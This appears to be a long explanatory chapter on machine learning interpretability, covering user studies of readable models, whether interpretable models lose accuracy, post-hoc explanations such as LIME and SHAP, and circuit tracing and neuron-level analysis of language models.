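Participants took longer on models that required more operations, whichever of the three types they were using, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Accuracy showed no clear trend for regressions and networks, perhaps because the study covered only a narrow range of sizes for each. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. No tree or regression in the study took that many operations, so we can't tell from the results whether people failed because of the number of operations or because the model was a network.

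### Rules or weights?

Trees did better than weighted sums in that study, but which does better can depend on the data. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people over 27,600 trials. Participants predicted how a small neural network would classify wines and mushrooms from six features, with the help of a small decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a random mixture of the two. The tree and the weights were both simplified versions of the network, and they agreed with it in 90 percent of the cases shown. In some trials people could see the tree or weights, and in others they had to rely on memory.

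For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for people who could see the weights. For wine, when people worked from memory, those who had seen the weights did better, with 72.3 percent correct compared with 63.9 percent for those who had seen the tree. Rawshan and colleagues think the results differed because the features of wine affect its class in a roughly linear way, while those of mushrooms don't. The mushroom trees were also slightly smaller.

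Participants' accuracy fell when they had to use a tree from memory instead of looking at it, from 78.7 to 63.9 percent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 percent for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. In earlier interviews with 24 students, people said they could forget a tree's cut-offs or which test came next, whereas with weights they often remembered only which features pushed the answer up or down. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to absorb. But participants also learned the right answer after each prediction, so some may have learned the pattern from the answers and hardly needed the weights. The study can't rule this out, because every group saw a tree or weights at some point.

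People did much worse when they had to change the network's output by changing one feature. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6 percent of trials with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. For mushrooms, the success rates with weights and rules didn't differ significantly. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for prediction, where guessing gets half the answers right, but there are good reasons why this task is harder.

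To change the answer of a model that uses weights, a person has to work out the current total, choose a feature, and divide the change she needs in the total by that feature's weight. One student had to bring a total of 290 below zero by changing a mushroom's height, which had a weight of 90, so he needed to reduce the height by a little over 3. Sometimes even the lowest realistic value of a feature isn't low enough. With a tree, a person has to follow the case down and find a test whose other branch ends in the opposite answer. Crossing the last cut-off usually works, but sometimes it only leads to another test.

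Many people seem to have avoided this work by repeating a change they had made before. Rawshan and colleagues' computer simulation of their participants suggested that people with rules did this in about 43 percent of trials, although it was the least successful strategy. The simulated participants also did better when they moved a feature well past the cut-off. A tree or set of weights that only approximates a network can put the boundary in the wrong place, so a person may read it correctly and still fail to change the network's output.

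*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested people on recommendations for groups, found a similar difference in effort. Participants took 112 to 114 seconds on average to answer a question about changing the result, compared with 48 to 59 seconds to predict one, probably because they had to run through the model several times.

### What slows readers down

For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions appeared in them, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to keep track of.

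Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra rule added about 1 second. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. People were slower when a concept was named and defined once than when its conditions were written out every time, by about 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, though a doctor who already knows what "hypertension" means would presumably not have this problem.

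None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate when asked whether a given change to the input would affect the answer. Slack and colleagues found no such drop for trees, probably because their participants had just worked through the original case.

The layout of a model also affects how well people understand it. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) describes a 2011 experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues asked 51 non-experts to classify cases with decision tables, trees and rules. The cases came from credit scoring. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them. A lender might therefore help its staff more by presenting a tree as a table than by removing one or two branches.

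### When the decisions are real

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, working with small models and with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 300 people who failed their screening questions, almost as many as they kept, and Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367. Some of those left out were probably rushing to get paid, but others may have found the models too hard, so the reported accuracies probably overstate how well the public would do.

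A study of people making real decisions gives little reason to expect experts to do better, even though they know what the features mean and can use the same model for months. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, whose employees decided how many products to send to each shop. Some recommendations came from a model they could interpret and others from one they couldn't, and the two models performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the uninterpretable model's recommendations and made better decisions with it.

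DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 people at the company, including ten who made these decisions. They concluded that employees sometimes rejected the interpretable model's advice because they overestimated how well they understood its workings. But employees also seem to have trusted the uninterpretable model because colleagues they respected had helped to develop and test it. Their involvement may therefore explain part of the difference.

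Seeing how the model worked did not help people tell when to follow it, either in the New York experiments or at the fashion company, but the mistakes were opposite. In the New York experiments, people who could see the weights stuck too closely to a bad prediction, while the fashion company's employees departed too often from good ones.

One reason may be that people judge a model's explanations by what they already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes another field experiment, in which feature-based explanations led to confirmation bias and affected decision-makers' confidence in the predictions. People tend to read such explanations as claims about causes, so their own beliefs about those causes affect how they judge the prediction. For example, a loan officer who thinks late payments are the best sign of trouble might trust a refusal based on late payments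 more than an equally sound one based on debt.

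## Is an interpretable model less accurate?

People usually defend a model that nobody can read by pointing to its accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Gambhir and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a type of model can approximate. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit only a few patterns, while a large neural network can fit almost any.

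Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes, very small models are about as accurate as black boxes. An outcome is noisy if the features don't fully determine it. For example, of two borrowers with identical records, one may repay while the other loses her job and defaults.

Breiman and Rudin partly disagree about what counts as simple. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin points out that he was grading CART, which chooses its splits greedily. Rudin also counts additive models and trees optimised as a whole as simple, provided they fit on a page. An additive model of reoffending can let the risk fall with age and then level off, whereas a linear model has to change the score by the same amount for every year.

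The dispute began with credit scoring. In a published comment on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) reported that a large scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

### When a restriction costs nothing

An interpretable model is sometimes, but not always, less accurate. If one type of model can approximate every function another type can, its best function is at least as accurate as the other's best, though the two may be equally accurate. Restricting a model's form reduces accuracy only if the restriction rules out the best predictor and every function close to it.

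Whether restricting a lender to an additive model leads to worse decisions can depend on the cut-off for refusing a loan. In the earlier lending example, borrowers default 40 percent of the time if they have both high debt and several late payments, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The best additive model predicts 32.5 percent for the risky group and at most 17.5 percent for the others. If the lender refuses people with a predicted risk of 25 percent or more, it refuses only the risky group, despite the model's errors. With a cut-off of 15 percent, it would also refuse two groups whose real risk is only 10 percent.

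A more expressive type of model can also be less accurate in practice. It includes a function at least as good as the best one a simpler type can offer, but training has to find that function from a limited number of cases, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in those cases instead.

### Why noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains in four steps why simple models often do well on noisy tabular data.

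**Noise makes errors more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and somebody flips 20 percent of the recorded outcomes at random. The model is now wrong in 26 percent of cases. These are the 8 percent it already got wrong whose outcomes stayed the same, and the 18 percent it got right whose outcomes flipped. The variance of a model's errors is $L(1-L)$, where $L$ is its error rate, so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

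**More variable errors make training results less reliable.** Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every good model satisfies

$$L - \hat{L} \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the error rate on the $n$ training cases, $L$ is the true error rate, $|R|$ is the number of good models and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them. If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.09 to 0.19 and nothing else changes, the second term grows by almost half. Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. The error rate of a slightly worse model would rise from 12 percent to 27.2 percent, and the gap between it and the better model would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

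**Developers respond by choosing a simpler type of model** when they notice that a complex one does much worse on held-back cases than in training. Semenova and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to four real data sets and using held-back cases to choose the depth of a CART tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree became.

**Simpler types of model contain a larger share of good models.** Allowing decision trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones. On 19 data sets, the share of models that were nearly as accurate as the best one fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features. When there are many good models, an even simpler one is likely to be among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set of nearly equally accurate models is guaranteed to include a simpler one.

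The argument makes it much less surprising that a scorecard can match a neural network, but it has gaps. Averaging hundreds of trees also makes predictions more stable, so simplifying isn't the only way to cope with noise. The bound also shrinks as $n$ grows, so a lender with millions of records can use a more complex model than one with a thousand. And the simpler type of model has to be able to approximate the pattern. If the risk is high only for borrowers with exactly one of two problems, adding noise won't make a plain additive model fit. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments.

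### What the benchmarks show

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of readable models. The researchers tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 data sets, and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79. They limited decision trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds of nodes.

For models that predict a number, the measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between their scores. Linear models ranked near the bottom. The EBM and symbolic regression also stayed near the top when the test cases had outcomes in a range missing from the training data, but decision trees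 fell in the ranking.

For yes-or-no outcomes, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's warnings that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. The EBM had a slight lead and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' scores overlapped too much to rank them. One reason may be that a yes-or-no prediction depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls, as with the lender's additive model. This can't fully explain the overlap, because the ranking was still unclear when Billa and colleagues scored the predicted probabilities instead.

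They compared readable models only with each other, so their results don't show what readability costs. They cite a 2025 study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. But the results in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that now covers 51 data sets, are less favourable. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss:

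| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM performed almost equally well. Tuning the models and then combining several tuned versions of each helped LightGBM far more, giving it a 240-point lead, which corresponds to beating the EBM about 80 percent of the time. Researchers who used LightGBM with its default settings could therefore easily conclude that a readable model is no less accurate.

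The loss in accuracy also varies greatly between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores averaged over the classes. On one data set, XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 0.716 and logistic regression scored 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression only 0.358. A decision tree scored 0.932 on that second data set, so if the tree was small enough to read, a developer who tried only logistic regression would have badly overestimated how much worse a readable model had to perform.

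The two largest gaps between XGBoost and logistic regression were on data sets where XGBoost scored above 0.94, which is consistent with the noise argument. But the third largest was on a data set where XGBoost scored only 0.638, so a low top score doesn't guarantee that simple models will score nearly as well.

### Pretrained models have raised the standard

Until recently, boosted trees were the main alternative to readable models for tabular data. Now there are also pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on huge numbers of other tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives such a model the records and outcomes of past borrowers along with a new applicant's record, and the model predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. One such model, TabPFN-3.5 from Prior Labs, has 220 million weights, and each prediction also depends on the past borrowers' records,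 so it is even harder to read than a set of boosted trees.

*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports a TabArena rating of 1866 for its model, compared with 1404 for LightGBM, the best of the tuned and combined boosted trees. That lead corresponds to winning about 93 percent of the time. Ratings depend on which methods take part, so these aren't comparable with the 2025 figures. *TabFM* (2026) reports that another pretrained model won most of its head-to-head comparisons against each tuned baseline. By the end of October, two newer models, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had overtaken TabPFN-3.5 on the leaderboard published in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

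Loan default is a noisy outcome, so it is a fair test of Rudin's claim that complex neural networks can't make much progress on noisy problems. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the neural network TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 data sets, so Rudin's claim now looks too strong. But CatBoost is also a black box, and a model can do better on nearly every data set by only a small margin, so this doesn't show that a good interpretable scorecard would do much worse.

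Elo ratings have the same weakness, because they count wins but ignore the margins. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports average accuracies on 55 data sets for six versions of one pretrained model, ranging from 82.79 to 83.33 percent. Three versions replace the usual final step with an explicit weighted average of past outcomes, and their accuracies were within 0.12 percentage points of that of a version with an opaque final step. A loan officer using one of these three could see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction, but not why the model treated them as similar to the applicant, because a neural network computes that similarity from 512 numbers per person.

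Pretrained models do less well when the new cases differ from the old ones. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets, includes tests on later time periods and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Jäger and colleagues found that tuned conventional neural networks still did best on both kinds of test, and on very large tables. Readable models gain little from this weakness. On the BeyondArena leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues published, tuned and combined linear models won only 29 percent of their comparisons on yes-or-no outcomes and 17 percent on numeric ones. The leaderboard's 41 methods don't include an EBM, which would probably have done better.

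### Why images and language are different

An additive model, such as a scorecard, can't come close to the best predictor at recognising cats from raw pixels, because it has to give each pixel its own separate effect. A column such as "late payments" already summarises something relevant about a borrower, but the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. If a cat moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixel values change and the right answer stays the same. Words pose a similar problem, since "bad" counts against a film in one review and for it in another that calls the film "not bad".

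Seet and colleagues point out that the columns of a table have no natural order, so swapping two of them loses no information. A neural network therefore can't gain from their order as it can from the arrangement of pixels or words. Seet and colleagues also argue that trees can't match neural networks on images and language because each test in a tree looks at only one feature.

Rudin agrees that large neural networks dominate these fields, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Images also differ from typical tabular data in that a single pixel means little on its own, and this difference seems at least as important. If someone randomly mislabelled a fifth of the cat photographs, the best predictor would still depend on shapes, and a scorecard that assigned points to individual pixels would still be useless.

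### What to test before giving up readability

Gambhir and colleagues suggest that the best choice is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the task. Developers need to try several kinds of interpretable model to find it. For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues found no reliable way to predict from a data set's properties which kind would do best. An EBM is a sensible start, followed by an optimised tree or scorecard if the model has to fit on a card. Optimised trees can take a hundred times longer to train than ordinary ones, but they are smaller and nearly as accurate.

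The developer also needs a strong black box for comparison, even if nobody plans to use it. Pretrained models have made it much faster to get one. On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5 typically took about two seconds per thousand training cases, while tuning LightGBM took about seven minutes. The test cases should resemble the ones the model will be used on, so a lender should train on older loans and test on newer ones.

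A small lead in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose a scorecard misjudges 900 of 5,000 applicants held back for testing, and a black box misjudges 870. If the two models disagree on 400 applicants, the black box is right on 215 of them and the scorecard on 185. Even if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven. The lender should also work out how much money the extra errors cost at its own cut-off, because a higher-rated model is worth nothing to the lender if the decisions stay the same.

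If the black box really is more accurate, the next step is to look at the cases that only it got right. They may share a pattern that a readable model could capture with one pair term, such as the combination of high debt and late payments. They may also point to problems in the data. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions.

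Some of the black box's lead in accuracy may also come from patterns that nobody would want to keep, such as the link between asthma and low risk in the pneumonia data. A developer who compares only test scores would count that extra accuracy in the black box's favour.

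## What can be learned about a model that is too large to read?

A lender that chooses a black box for its accuracy can still investigate it. The lender can change an applicant's features, run the model again and compare the outputs, all without seeing the weights. If it has the weights, it can also measure the signals inside the network while the model makes a decision. If the model writes text, the lender can ask it to explain its decision. These methods all give post-hoc explanations, which may not match what the model computed, so each needs to be checked.

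### Copying a small part of the model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour around one case. Suppose a black box refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 40 percent and two late payments. LIME generates a few thousand similar applicants by varying her features, runs the black box on all of them, and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs. The applicants most like her count most in the fit. The weights in the sum estimate how each feature affects the predicted risk of people like her.

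Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in a 2016 paper, which is also the source of the husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf. They deliberately trained the classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. They then showed 27 students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of the pictures LIME highlighted, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

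The user has to decide how similar the made-up applicants should be to the real one. Suppose the black box predicts a risk of 10 percent for people with debt ratios under 35 percent and 40 percent for everyone else. If LIME varies her debt ratio only between 38 and 42, the predicted risk never changes, so debt gets a weight of zero. If it varies the ratio between 20 and 60, debt gets a positive weight. Both weights are correct for the ranges used. Mittelstadt describes an unavoidable trade-off between how insightful such an approximation is, how simple it is, and how much of the model it covers. A user can test whether the weighted sum predicts the black box's output well for other applicants in the range, but a good fit there is not evidence of a good fit for people outside it.

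### Dividing up a prediction

Shapley values take the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its prediction for a baseline, and divide it among the features. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

Imagine turning the baseline applicant into the real one by changing one feature at a time. Each change moves the prediction by some amount, which can depend on the features that have already changed. The method therefore averages the amount over every possible order:

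$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. $v(S)$ is the prediction when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The term in brackets is the effect of changing feature $i$ after the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In a linear model, $\phi_i$ is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

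The formula gives a surprising result even with two inputs. One example uses the input (1,1), the baseline (0,0), and two rules. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR outputs 1 if at least one is.

| | Output at (0,0) | At (1,0) | At (0,1) | At (1,1) | Contribution of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under AND, an input adds nothing if it changes first and 1 if it changes last, so its average contribution is 0.5. Under OR, it adds 1 if it changes first and nothing if it changes last, which also averages 0.5. Because the averages are the same, they show how much each input counts but not how the rule combines them.

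This could mislead a loan applicant badly. Suppose she has high debt and several late payments, and her predicted risk is 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for a baseline applicant with neither problem. Three different models could all give these predictions:

| How the model combines the problems | Risk with one problem | Contribution of each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only both together raise the risk | 10% | +15 points |
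| Their effects add up | 25% | +15 points |
| Either one raises it fully | 40% | +15 points |

If the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 20 percent or more, paying down her debt gets her approved only if the model raises the risk for the two problems together and not for either alone. She can't tell from the two contributions of 15 points whether it does.

Better software wouldn't change this result, because it follows from conditions that most people would want. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four such conditions: the contributions add up to the whole difference, interchangeable features get equal contributions, a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions. In the AND and OR cases, where the whole difference is 1, the first two conditions are enough to give each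 feature 0.5.

A user can recover the missing information by also calculating the interaction between inputs. For two inputs, this is the output with both changed, minus the outputs with each changed alone, plus the baseline output. It equals 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 when the effects add up. But a model with 40 features has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so a complete account soon becomes as hard to read as the model.

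Exact Shapley values for 40 features can also require about a trillion combinations, so software usually samples some of the orders, though fast exact methods exist for ensembles of decision trees. Many of the combinations are unrealistic. Changing one feature at a time might produce a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in her current job, and the black box's output for her affects the result even though nobody like her exists. Some versions avoid this by averaging over realistic values of the features not yet changed, but then a feature the model ignores can get a contribution because it is correlated with one the model uses.

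### When explanations conflict

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, text and images. They checked whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. The methods often disagreed, but how often depended on the model and on how many top features were compared. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met the problem in their own work and tended to settle it by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

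Some of these disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a very small change in a feature. If the predicted risk jumps at a debt ratio of 35 percent and is flat on either side, the gradient for an applicant at 40 percent is zero. The Shapley value can still be large, because it compares the applicant with a baseline on the other side of the jump.

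*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for some methods and types of model, someone who uses the contributions to infer how the model responds to small changes around a case may do no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and for which the contributions to a sum of models are the sums of the contributions to each model. SHAP and another popular method, integrated gradients, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in almost any way near a given case without changing much elsewhere, which neural networks easily are.

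A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the baseline debt ratio is 20 percent, with a risk of 10 percent, and the applicant's is 40 percent, with a risk of 40 percent. Debt is the only feature, so its contribution must be the full 30 points. This is true whether the risk rises steadily between those two ratios or climbs to 50 percent at a debt ratio of 35 percent and then falls. But a slightly lower debt ratio would reduce her risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

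The theorem is about what can happen across all models of a flexible type, so it doesn't show that Shapley values are usually uninformative about the models people train. It also doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, whose results need not add up to the difference from the baseline. The paper's practical advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. In this example, the applicant could run the model again with a debt ratio of 39 to learn whether a lower ratio would help.

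### Tracing a decision through a network

Running a model on altered inputs can show that a feature affects its output, but not how the network uses that feature. To find out how, researchers examine the network's internals, and most of their recent work is on language models.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each of its layers typically has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons. A neuron adds weighted signals, much as the toy lender's formula does, and applies a curved function to the total. Researchers would like to follow a decision from neuron to neuron, but they have long believed that many neurons each respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

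Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, gets around this by replacing the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build a graph for one prediction:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero for any one token. Each unit can affect its own layer and all later ones.
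2. Put these units in place of the neurons and add corrections for their errors, so that the prediction on this prompt matches the original exactly.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for this prompt, which makes the direct effect of one unit on another linear.
4. Draw an arrow from each active unit or token to the later units and outputs it affects, then remove the parts that have little influence on the prediction.
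5. Look at texts that activate the remaining units, name the units and group similar ones.

Researchers call these units "features", but the network calculates them internally, unlike the features of a loan applicant. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the unit it starts from times a weight, and the strengths of the arrows into a unit add up to the total signal it receives. The graph is therefore like a long series of the contribution tables used for linear models, with each table's results feeding into the next.

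In one example, the prompt introduces a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with an N, and the model continues with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote that word's first letter, and from there to units that promote "DAG". Other units respond to being in the middle of an acronym.

### How much does circuit tracing explain?

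The best-known figure for circuit tracing is that the replacement network, without any corrections, chose the same next token as a small 18-layer model 50 percent of the time. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, so it left out the easiest cases. The figure measures how well the replacement imitates the model, not how many decisions people could explain, since two networks can choose the same token for different reasons. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimates this more directly, reporting that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

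Even these explanations are partial. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers have to choose how much to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues report how a completeness score falls as the graph for another made-up acronym shrinks. The score reflects how much of the input to the graph's important parts comes from units and tokens still in the graph.

| Units and other points kept | Completeness |
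|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 points is about as much as a person can take in, but it leaves a lot unexplained, even though the prompt had a fairly simple answer.

To check a graph, researchers suppress a unit in the original model and see whether the later effects match the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one unit's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second unit of suppressing the first. This supports using the graphs to form hypotheses about particular steps. The replacement model as a whole was less faithful to the original. One layer after a change, the two responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

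Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can also miss the most interesting part of a decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to a unit that responds to tokens after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other dates. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". A lender would have the same problem if its model's decision depended mainly on which line of an application the attention part selected.

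### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to trace. SLIM does something similar for scorecards by penalizing each feature used. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a much stricter constraint to small language models, forcing nearly all the weights to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections.

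They then tested the models on simple tasks in the programming language Python. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the whole procedure. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another signals whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that signal to the end of the text, where the model chooses the matching mark. The model could still do the task when they removed everything else from the network, but failed when they removed these few parts. Across their tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

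This is the closest anyone has come to reading a language model as one reads a decision tree, but it has worked only for very simple decisions. A fully traced circuit for quotation marks does not help explain a decision that needs thousands of parts. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody could afford to build a leading chatbot this way.

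### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on ordinary neurons too early. One discouraging result had come from a 2023 study of a small language model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, a large open model. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles seemed to have one main job and another 7 percent two related jobs, while 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

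Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to gradual growth during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things. What counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement, and the percentages depend on how many weak responses one includes. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against treating the result as precise.

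*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such descriptions on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95 percent of the time when it had to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since for a neuron that responds to Colorado, the model only has to tell passages about Colorado from passages about anything else. Predicting how strongly the neuron responds at each token is harder. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted responses, they undid 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.

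In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it would still hold if a neuron added one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another.

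These results make neurons a more attractive starting point for tracing decisions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are a popular type of second network that splits internal signals into simpler units. The team then traced circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the risk that a replacement network works differently from the original. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found that their trained units did substantially better than neurons on every measure they used, so the choice between neurons and trained units isn't settled.

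### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

A model made of readable neurons can still be too large to read. Tigges and colleagues found that they could set the weakest 92 percent of neuron responses to zero while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one per second, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token would take more than three days.

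A single decision may depend on far fewer neurons than are needed to preserve all the model's predictions, but small gaps in the descriptions still add up. If 3 percent of neurons are unexplained and a decision depends on 20 neurons chosen at random, there is about a 54 percent chance that all 20 have an explanation. With 100 neurons, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The neurons in a real circuit aren't chosen at random, but the calculation shows how a method can explain nearly every neuron and still leave many decisions only partly explained.

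inneratom-ai also questions how general the Goodfire results are. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach an expert. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, which sorts tokens differently. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret, though some of the work probably does.

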